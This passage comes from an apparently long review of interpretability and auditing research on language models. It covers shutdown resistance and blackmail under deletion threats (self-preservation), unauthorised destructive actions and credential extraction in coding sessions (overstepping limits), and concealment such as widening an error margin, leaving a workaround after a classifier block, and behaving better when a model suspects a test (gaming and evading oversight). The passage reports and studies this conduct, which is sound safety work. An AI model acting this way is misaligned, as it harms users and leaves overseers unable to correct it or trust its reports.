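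Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested transfer at the level of attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their analysis used 69 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned reply. They used 50 to find the heads, ten to choose a layer and check the selection, and nine for the final tests.

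For each of the three models, they averaged the internal states over the tokens of each reply and subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one to get a misalignment direction at every layer. Then they ran the original Qwen model and the fine-tuned one on the same prompt and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original. They scored each head by how much closer this moved the layer 23 state at the last prompt token to the misalignment direction. Patching works with a single prompt here because the two runs come from different models.

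They kept the five highest-scoring heads out of 368 candidates for each model. Three heads were in all three sets. Two random sets of five would share 0.07 heads on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the heads nearest to layer 23 may have an advantage in all three models.

As each model replied to the nine final prompts, the researchers replaced the outputs of its five heads with those of the original Qwen model. They sampled 16 replies per prompt, or 144 per condition, and another language model judged them. For comparison, they also replaced the outputs of ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

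| Model's fine-tuning data | Misaligned replies, no change | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

On new prompts, replacing each selected set of heads lowered misalignment more than replacing any of its ten random sets, without making the replies less coherent. For the medical model, though, the advantage over random heads was only 10.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2. More than half of its misalignment remained after the replacement, compared with about a quarter in the finance and sports models. The effect was also weaker for the medical model in a separate check on the ten validation prompts. Copying all five heads into the original model closed about 22% of the gap along the misalignment direction for the medical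 model and about half for the other two.

Haseeb and Tahir then asked whether the three shared heads do the same work in each model. They took the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model, inserted them into another, and measured how much the second model preferred the misaligned reply to the aligned one, using the average log-probability per token. The score is a ratio like R in the first section:

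recovery = (S_donor − S_original) / (S_own − S_original)

S_own is the preference when the model uses its own heads' outputs, S_original when those outputs come from the original Qwen model, and S_donor when they come from the other fine-tuned model. For the finance model, the average preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original ones and −0.037 with those from the medical model. The ratio is therefore (−0.037 + 0.107) / (0.013 + 0.107), or about 0.58. Haseeb and Tahir compute the ratio for each prompt, then average, and report 0.59. The other five combinations gave 0.83 to 1.19, where 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own.

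The results behind these averages vary widely, from 0.02 on one prompt for one combination to 2.73 on another. The test also used fixed replies, so it doesn't show that swapped heads would produce the same rate of misaligned answers when the model writes freely. The medical model wrote all the reply pairs, including those for the finance and sports models, although Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using a model's own replies. If this had favoured the medical model, the selected heads would probably have worked best there, but they worked worst.

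The heads may be shared because the model uses them for almost everything. In Li and Subramani's study, the sets of heads and MLPs that mattered were largely the same across tasks. With one of their two methods, disabling a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's set. Individual neurons were more specific to a task, but few of the same neurons mattered from one example to the next.

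Haseeb and Tahir have some evidence that the five medical heads don't play a purely general role. Replacing them hardly changed the preferences of a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, and didn't change any model's score on 30 mathematics questions by more than one. But those checks are small, and the results fit equally well with the heads being general-purpose carriers of information whose inputs changed because fine-tuning altered earlier layers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their patches can't separate a change in a head from a change in what reaches it.

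All three models also started from the same weights, so the transfer Haseeb and Tahir found is between closely related models. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Head 4 of layer 21 has no counterpart at the same position in a Llama or Gemma model, so an auditor with a different model would have to search again, and would need misaligned replies from that model to start.

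## Prompt edits compared with activation-reading tools

Most of the failures described so far came from attacks, or from models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave. Models also behave oddly on ordinary prompts, and an auditor can often find the cause by changing the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this in a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), then used its results to test whether tools that read a model's internal states help predict an edit's effect. This is the most direct test of such tools on behaviours that researchers did not deliberately induce.

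### How CHIVE finds a cause

CHIVE collects 30 replies from the target model to each prompt. About nine in ten of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the 30 replies and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. It follows up prompts that score at least 3 if the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of the replies. For each of these prompts, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer from a single reply. The question stays the same throughout, so the behaviour's rates before and after a prompt edit are comparable.

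In the third step, the investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects a fresh batch of 30 replies and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. A judge model then scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. For the evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations that averaged at least 8 over five scores. One investigation cost them about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models.

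In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script of about 50 lines. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the two parameters to a and b, which doesn't change what the code does, reduced the errors to 1 in 30 replies.

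Other edits narrowed down the cause. With only max renamed, the model got the range wrong about 17% of the time, and with only min renamed, about 7%. Renaming them "upper" and "lower" gave an error rate of 57%, so the problem comes from pairs of names that suggest the two ends of a range. Removing the rest of the script left the error rate at about 93%, which rules out the surrounding code as the cause. Even adding a comment that explained what the parameters do only reduced it to 73%.

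The renamed script and the original would make a good contrast pair for activation patching, since they differ in a few short names and their tokens probably line up. They also come from a real user's request, so they avoid the contrived wording that optimised searches tend to produce. Karvonen and colleagues did not patch them. Their experiments establish which features of the prompt produce a behaviour, and do not examine the model's internals.

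### Testing the reading tools

Each investigation supplies up to four claims for the test, two true and two false. A claim describes one edit and predicts that it will change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims in between. Renaming the parameters cut the error rate from 87% to 3%, so that claim is true. Removing the surrounding script changed it by about six points, so a claim about that edit would be false. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit worth trying.

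The wide gap guards against chance differences. If the true rate is near one half, two batches of 30 replies from the same prompt will typically differ by about 13 points, so a 15-point change may be due to chance, while a 50-point change is very unlikely to be. However, the test covers only strong causes of frequent behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of replies, even an edit that eliminates it can't produce a true claim.

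In the transcript-only baseline, the predictor (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) reads the transcript and one claim and gives the probability that the claim is true. Other predictors can also make up to five calls to one of the three reading tools before answering. A call to the activation oracle covers one question. A call to either autoencoder covers up to 32 token positions, and the SAE lists the 15 most active latents at each.

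Karvonen and colleagues filtered out claims with vague mechanisms, edits whose effect did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the AUROC on these claims, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Information available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
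| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the baseline for any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without written reasoning. With two or ten tool calls instead of five, or 16 or 64 positions instead of 32, differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, all within chance. Removing the filters raised the number of Gemma claims to 4,433 but made no difference to the result. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without any uplift.

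A baseline of 0.81 leaves room for improvement, so a ceiling on the scores probably doesn't explain why the tools didn't help. For the Qwen model with written reasoning, where the baseline was higher at 0.87, Karvonen and colleagues also looked at just the claims where the transcript-only predictor had been unsure. The predictor's AUROC on those claims was 0.78, and the tools still did not help. But nobody knows how high a perfect reader of the internals could score, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone runs the edit.

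### Why the readings did not help

The tools did influence the predictor. On the randomNum transcript, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In another case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and the model made a tool call for the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32. However, changing the default removed the behaviour.

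To see why such losses cancelled the gains, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model read the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. Only three of these claims (0.6%) had a description containing an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Reading the descriptions of every token, not only those the predictor had picked, raised this to 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of tokens doesn't explain why such statements were rare. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but combining them with the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by only 0.001.

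When a tool changed the predictor's answer, the new answer was usually "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones. The predictor seems to have treated a cause's absence from the descriptions as evidence against the claim. An auditor could make the same mistake, because a description that omits a feature of the prompt is weak evidence that the feature had no influence.

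The way these autoencoders are trained may explain the missing causes. One model turns an internal state into text, a second turns the text back into a state, and training rewards them when the rebuilt state is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this tests only whether the text picks out the right state. Suppose a description says that the state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the state, the second could be false or missing and the score would hardly change.

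Šekrst and Geld make a philosophical argument and ran no experiment of their own. Their argument fits the 0.6% figure, because the training objective does not reward statements about what a state does. They also note that the models first learn from Claude-written summaries of the text preceding each state, which may be why so much of what the descriptions contain is already in the transcript. The argument does not apply in the same form to activation oracles, which learn to answer questions.

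Defenders of these tools say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which the auditor then tests by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause, ten times per model. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

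There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have affected the wording. One of the findings, that Claude picks a rhyme word before writing the line, could also have been in the models' training data, because other researchers had published it in 2025. Even so, given this result, anyone who credits a tool with a discovery should first check whether a language model could have guessed it.

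### What the null result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering from the test because each label is the measured result of an intervention. A predictor that can intervene on the prompt or inside the model could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The result is therefore not evidence for or against patching. The test did not cover gradient attribution either.

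The behaviours were also simple. Most were coding mistakes or unusual choices in a story, with a cause that someone could edit in the prompt. Anyone able to sample from the model could have found the cause by running that edit, so a high score would have been useful only as evidence that a tool can be trusted where no clean edit exists. Failure on these easier, checkable cases is discouraging for the harder ones but not conclusive, because a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly than one that misreads a function. Tools of the same kinds have done better on planted behaviours, where the readings often contain something that doesn't belong in the conversation.

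A commenter on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, who appears to be Samuel Marks, one of the paper's authors, considers the test fair and counts the result against the tools. But he says it did not cover the cases where he expects the tools to help most. One is a model that refrains from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. The black-box check would be to make the scenario more realistic, but it is very hard to stage a convincing opportunity to kill a person. Another is a reply with a flaw that is too subtle for people to notice but that the model has detected. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating the tools' output as only suggestive evidence for causal claims generally, including those in safety reports on new models.

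### Shutdown resistance explained from outside

Prompt edits have also been useful where a model's actions seemed to reveal a motive. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown script to finish a task. Many readers saw this as a sign of self-preservation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines the same scenario. The team worked from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and explained the behaviour without examining the model's internal states.

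In the scenario, the model solves a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. On the third request, it learns that the next request will shut down the machine before the model has submitted its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that next request immediately, so a model that looked around the file system before allowing the shutdown counted as a failure. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage.

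| Version of the scenario | Immediate compliance, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| User message warns of a possible shutdown and tells the model to allow it | 84% |
| User message also ranks this above all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

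Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes. In the last three versions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, across 500 episodes each. Google DeepMind concluded that the model resisted because two instructions conflicted and nothing indicated which mattered more. The model's reasoning fits this explanation. In every failure after an advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its work. In 89% of those failures, it had also written that getting round the shutdown might be the real puzzle. One author compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume the announcement is part of the game.

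The edits have weaknesses that CHIVE's filters are meant to catch. The step from 84% to 100% changed two things, because the new message also included an instruction to keep requesting tasks. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, so some of the improvement may come from clarifying what counts as complying. They also tested the threat of replacement only with the clarified instructions, where compliance was already complete and a mild aversion to replacement could not show up. Repeating the test with the 84% version would show whether the threat changed the rate.

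Palisade's results are harder to explain by ambiguity alone. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* lists increasingly firm instructions, the last of which puts allowing the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that models obeyed the instruction less often in the system prompt than in the user's message. Developers normally use the system prompt for rules that should take priority.

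Google DeepMind ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the scenario and confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. It took this as further evidence that models are overly sensitive to wording, which makes the scenario too noisy to reveal a weak preference for survival. It did not claim to have ruled out such a preference.

Commenters disagreed about what the edits had explained. One argued that a model which works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task is reasoning exactly as safety researchers fear, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighs this reasoning. An author replied that a model protecting a task it has just received differs from one that wants to survive in every context, and that only the second would make clear instructions an unreliable safeguard. They agree on the numbers and on much of the mechanism. They disagree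 about whether reasoning that protects the current task is already the danger, and neither a prompt edit nor a patch could settle that.

Similar edits have weakened other alarming stories. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and was told to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, when Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the model's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. *Model Incrimination* (2026) turns this approach into a two-step protocol and applies it to six simulated environments. The investigator reads the model's written reasoning for hypotheses, then tests them by changing the environment. The reasoning need not be faithful, because it only has to suggest what to change.

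### What patching can add to an edit that works

A prompt edit that changes a behaviour identifies a cause by measuring the model's replies. Edits can also be run on closed models such as o3, and they can't push the model into an internal state that no prompt produces. However, about one in ten of CHIVE's claims failed to reproduce when a second agent made the described edit in its own words. Even so, patching would usually give the same answer about which part of the input caused a behaviour, but more slowly.

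Patching can show where the edited text takes effect. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied an edit whose effect they had already measured. They gave two small open models accounts of moral disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, with or without a sentence from the user suggesting that the writer was. The suggestion lowered agreement with the community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. A search of 500 replies from each model found that 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek acknowledged the suggestion.

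Im and colleagues gave the model prompts with and without the suggestion, each followed by the same fixed reply, and compared its predictions for each next token. Keeping the reply fixed avoids comparing two sampled replies, which soon diverge. They then trained a small network to edit the model's states at a middle layer so that the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other, and used gradients to find which edits had the most effect. These were mostly on the words of the question, which follows the suggestion in the prompt, and on filler tokens such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation.

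They tested this by patching the original model's own states, without the trained network. They scored each patch by the share of the difference between the two sets of predictions that it removed, much like R in the first section. Patching the question and the filler tokens together removed 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the selected tokens removed roughly 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

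Patching showed that a line break in the reply carries part of a user's opinion, which the prompt edit could not have revealed. But more than 80% of the effect lies elsewhere or depends on more states than these patches changed. The study covers only one suggestion, and the finding has no obvious use yet. The best way for an auditor to check whether the suggestion biased the answer is still to delete it from the prompt and ask again.

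Activation-reading tools have a clearer use in monitoring. Testing 5 to 15 edits with 30 replies each takes 150 to 450 extra replies per prompt, too many for a developer to run on every conversation. Reading a signal from the model's internal states would take little computation by comparison. But as the work on prompt injections showed, a developer can train such a detector without patching activations, and a monitor that reads only text may be enough. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of CHIVE's claims to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

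The same experiments tested whether a model can use information about itself that other models lack. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. This is evidence against an easily accessible internal signal about a model's own behaviour, although the model may need more training data before it can use one.

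The best reason to patch is that it may lead to a repair that no prompt edit can provide. Editing the prompt fixes the problem when the cause is in text the developer controls, as with the clarified shutdown instruction, but a developer can't rename the parameters in every user's code. Patching the randomNum pair might show that the misreading passes through a few components, which the developer could then adjust, much as Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the influence of jailbreak suffixes. The obvious alternative is to train the model on functions with misleading names, which CHIVE can generate. A fair test would compare the two repairs on new functions, and on functions whose parameters called min and max really are the bounds, where an overcorrected model would make the opposite mistake.

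## Internal readings after automated audits of frontier models

Before releasing its models, Anthropic examines them with the same kinds of reading tools that did not help with ordinary failures in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models. Typically, an automated audit or a review of transcripts finds a behaviour, and researchers then examine the model's internal states around it.

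The cards contain three kinds of claim about those states, and each needs different evidence. A representation claim is that a concept, such as rule-breaking, was present in the model's state at some moment. An active latent or a probe can support it. A causal claim is that the representation made the action more or less likely, which requires evidence from an intervention such as steering or patching. A belief claim is that the model took something to be true, for instance that it was in a test or that its action was wrong. Nothing measures a belief directly, so an auditor can only change the circumstances that ought to strengthen or weaken it and check whether the readings and the behaviour change as expected.

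### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

During its training in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more and more often that a safety scenario looked like a test. Models rarely take harmful actions after making such a remark, so good scores may partly reflect the suspicion. Discarding the runs that contain the remark would solve this only if the model always stated its suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out whether unstated suspicion also improved the model's behaviour.

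The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity rose most on scenarios built to tempt the model into misconduct. The latent labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose most on a set of synthetic temptations. The researchers measured activity on that set from the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the rise.

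That supports a claim about what the model represents. To test whether those representations affect its behaviour, the researchers collected 14 directions related to tests or fiction. Ten were sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. They computed the other four from contrast pairs, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario.", by subtracting the model's state at the end of one sentence from its state at the end of the other. They then reran the scenarios, steering the model away from one direction at a time at every token.

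| Scenarios | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | mostly 0 to 5%, at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering along ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions on the synthetic temptations, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the increase. This control is a better match for the chosen latents than for the four contrast-pair directions, whose sizes varied. One of those four directions contrasts being tested with having a conversation. In one example, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files during a maintenance window and didn't mention a test, while the model steered along this direction did its routine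 work and deleted the files. Unspoken suspicion of a test may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning that normally precedes such a deletion, and Anthropic says the steering may have impaired its thinking.

Shih and colleagues showed that steering can work through a state the model never reaches on its own, so it matters what the latents do in unsteered runs. The final model mentioned a test too often to leave enough other replies for a reliable analysis, so Anthropic sampled ten replies to each of the 100 synthetic temptations from an earlier snapshot. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the latents' activity separated aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. This counts against the causal claim, but the analysis could miss a real effect, because latents that are highly active on every temptation could reduce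 misconduct on all of them and still hardly predict which reply goes wrong.

Anthropic concluded that suspicion of being tested accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. Even when steered to suppress that suspicion, the model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the synthetic temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. The comparison favours Sonnet 4, because Anthropic left that model unsteered and expects other Claude models to react to tests as well. However, the researchers could not steer Sonnet 4.5 harder without making its text incoherent, and suppressing the suspicion more completely might have led to more misconduct. The synthetic temptations also closely resemble scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training.

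The team repeated the steering during automated audits, using 50 scenarios that an auditor model played out over several turns. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, clearly more than steering random latents did. In one audit, which included user data marked "Do Not Use", the unsteered model left the data out, while the steered model trained on it and wrote that this violated the policy. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions, and it did not start to pursue its own goals.

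Reading the transcripts could not have produced this estimate of how the model acts when it is less suspicious. The black-box alternative is to rewrite each scenario until the model mistakes it for real use, which the work on Petri showed to be hard. Steering is quicker, but it may put the model in a state that no real prompt produces.

Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, with random directions built from contrast pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing the representations of evaluation again increased misaligned behaviour moderately, mostly in the form of cooperation with users' attempts at misuse. No steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and misaligned behaviour stayed below the levels in unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

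### Destructive actions in coding sessions

The fullest white-box study in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview began with behaviour seen when employees used the model in Claude Code, a tool that lets it run commands in a programmer's project. Early versions sometimes took unauthorised actions that were hard to reverse, such as overwriting another developer's branch, deleting files without being asked, or altering a live database in response to a diagnostic question.

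The researchers cut the transcripts off just before the destructive action and sampled new continuations. The model was generally less likely to act destructively when it reasoned in writing first. They then steered the model with many directions representing emotions or personality traits. They derived the emotion directions from the model's internal states on stories about characters who feel those emotions, and the trait directions from prompting models to adopt different personalities. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model reason less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

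The same pattern appeared without steering. The researchers compared turns before a destructive command with turns before a pause to think in otherwise similar transcripts. Positive emotions were more active before the destructive commands, and negative emotions and the careful traits were less active. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary that takes its values from the card's chart, the gap for positive emotions grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the five preceding actions. If both groups follow bell curves, a gap of 0.6 means that a random destructive run has a higher reading than a random pausing run only about two times in three, which is too little for a monitor to act on alone.

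Anthropic's explanation is that positive states push the model to act at once and negative ones push it to stop and think. Two kinds of evidence support the causal claim, which is more than most such studies offer. The card describes no control with random directions for this experiment, and the researchers chose the reported groups from the panel because their effects were reliable. Still, a general disturbance would be unlikely to raise the rate for calm emotions and lower it for tense ones. A reader of the transcripts would also be unlikely to guess the link to a calm state. The more useful finding, that written reasoning protects against destructive commands, came from sampling the model again and needed no access to its internals.

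Anthropic had less success in tracing how training produced these behaviours. It gave the same truncated transcripts to the pretrained model and the final one. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most during post-training, while concealment and destructive actions had declined modestly. The researchers couldn't tie these changes to particular representations, because the effect of steering with a latent often changed during training. They also found no clear correlation between a latent's steering effect and how much its activity rose, much as Vetter and colleagues had found in small open models. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data for key phrases and commands found examples that had reinforced the behaviour.

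### From an active latent to a belief

In another session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the environment lacked the credentials it needed. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and later tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

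Anthropic found that steering with this latent in either direction reduced the search for credentials. With the latent suppressed, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. With it amplified, the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderately amplifying such a latent increased the misconduct, while amplifying it more strongly led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the act and its bad connotation, and that the connotation has the stronger effect when activity is high. In support, it notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to this latent are all negative and agitated, though the highest similarity is only 0.13, where 1 means identical. An auditor who finds such a latent active therefore can't infer whether it increases or reduces the misconduct.

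Anthropic also used latents to search training transcripts. It selected latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged a transcript when the activation of one of them reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude models grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one episode, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this.

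Anthropic wrote that the model internally represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong, and worried that rewarding the episode could teach it to do wrong in other situations. The claim about wrongness is based on the label of a guilt latent. The card reports no steering with this latent, so it may have restrained the model, encouraged it or done neither. One could test the interpretation by telling the model in the prompt that emptying the files is acceptable and checking whether the latent stops activating. The latent was shown to be useful for finding an odd episode among more transcripts than people could read, but the card doesn't show whether a language model reading the same transcripts would have found it too.

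Claims about a model's beliefs can also be stronger in a summary than in the analysis behind it. In one episode, the model tried to put a flag that skips permission checks into a script, and a safety classifier blocked it. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a way for the user to add the flag later. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active, but descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's detailed analysis concluded that the latents tracked the circumvention of a check, without showing that the model considered it wrong. Yet the overview in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* includes this episode among those whose active latents indicate that the model was "aware" its actions were deceptive. Anthropic similarly wrote in its card for the later Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses show the model is aware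 that its reckless actions are transgressive.

Karvonen and colleagues object to this use of the tools, although three of the four also helped to develop natural-language autoencoders. Most case studies in system cards don't report what someone would conclude from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the internal reading added. In one Mythos Preview episode, for example, the model accidentally saw an answer that its instructions forbade it to look up, and submitted it. It also widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents for avoiding suspicion were active, but the model's written reasoning had already revealed what it was doing.

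Karvonen and colleagues also point out that claims about a model's beliefs often imply causal claims. For example, the claim that a model regarded a permissions bypass as legitimate is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would not otherwise have attempted the bypass. Testing this requires changing the prompt or the model's internals, and a clean change is often hard to design. Many readings are also taken after the action, when a record that something deceptive has happened may look like an intention to deceive. They want causal claims to be treated as only suggestive until the tools do better on cases that can be checked.

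Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools, because no other method gives evidence about internal states. A reading can be useful even when it only corroborates the transcript, and one that mentions concealment unprompted may be worth following up. Researchers who write system cards also tend to pursue unusually specific or surprising readings, which may carry more information than the average reading in the CHIVE test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future studies state which findings the transcript already shows.

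Automated audits found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what a tool had returned. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this behaviour in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and checked their interpretation by a second method. In one example, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took to mean that it had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

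They then used gradients to trace how latents influenced the answer. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active from the original question onwards, and the model's own result influenced the answer more strongly than the tool's did. This supports the claim that the answer came from the earlier calculation. The claim about intent is weaker because it relies on earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and the CHIVE results showed that such descriptions often leave out what matters. A simple further test would be to change the size of the tool's error. A model that relies on its own arithmetic should behave differently when the task is too hard to do without the tool.

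### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic has also used natural-language autoencoders to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. For Mythos Preview, the researchers used an autoencoder to describe the model's internal state at the colon that opens each of its turns, and a grader checked each description for signs that the model suspected an evaluation. They excluded audits that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. In 465 internal Claude Code transcripts with about 2,700 turns, seven turns (0.3%) showed unspoken awareness and none showed it in words.

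Besides being tests, the audits contain shutdown threats and weapons deals, which the coding sessions mostly don't. Anthropic notes that spurious readings may be more common in real high-stakes situations. Individual examples are also hard to interpret. In one, the model plays a shopping assistant for a darknet market, and a user tries to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refuses and reasons about nuclear proliferation, while the autoencoder describes a safety evaluation. Almost anyone reading the transcript would suspect a test. The autoencoder's description is some evidence that the model's internal state contained the same suspicion, but the autoencoder is itself an earlier version of the model and may have drawn the inference on its own. A separate probe, built from prompts with and without an explicit mention of testing, correlated only weakly with these readings.

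Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure more thoroughly on Opus 4.6, using seven alignment evaluations and nine evaluations of capabilities such as coding and science questions. They read 50 random tokens from each transcript's replies and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 resulting descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

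The grader flagged two of 50 real Claude Code transcripts (4%) for awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate below 1% for real Claude.ai conversations. The measured rate exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The rate at which the model mentioned being tested exceeded 5% only in a scenario that tempts it to blackmail an engineer.

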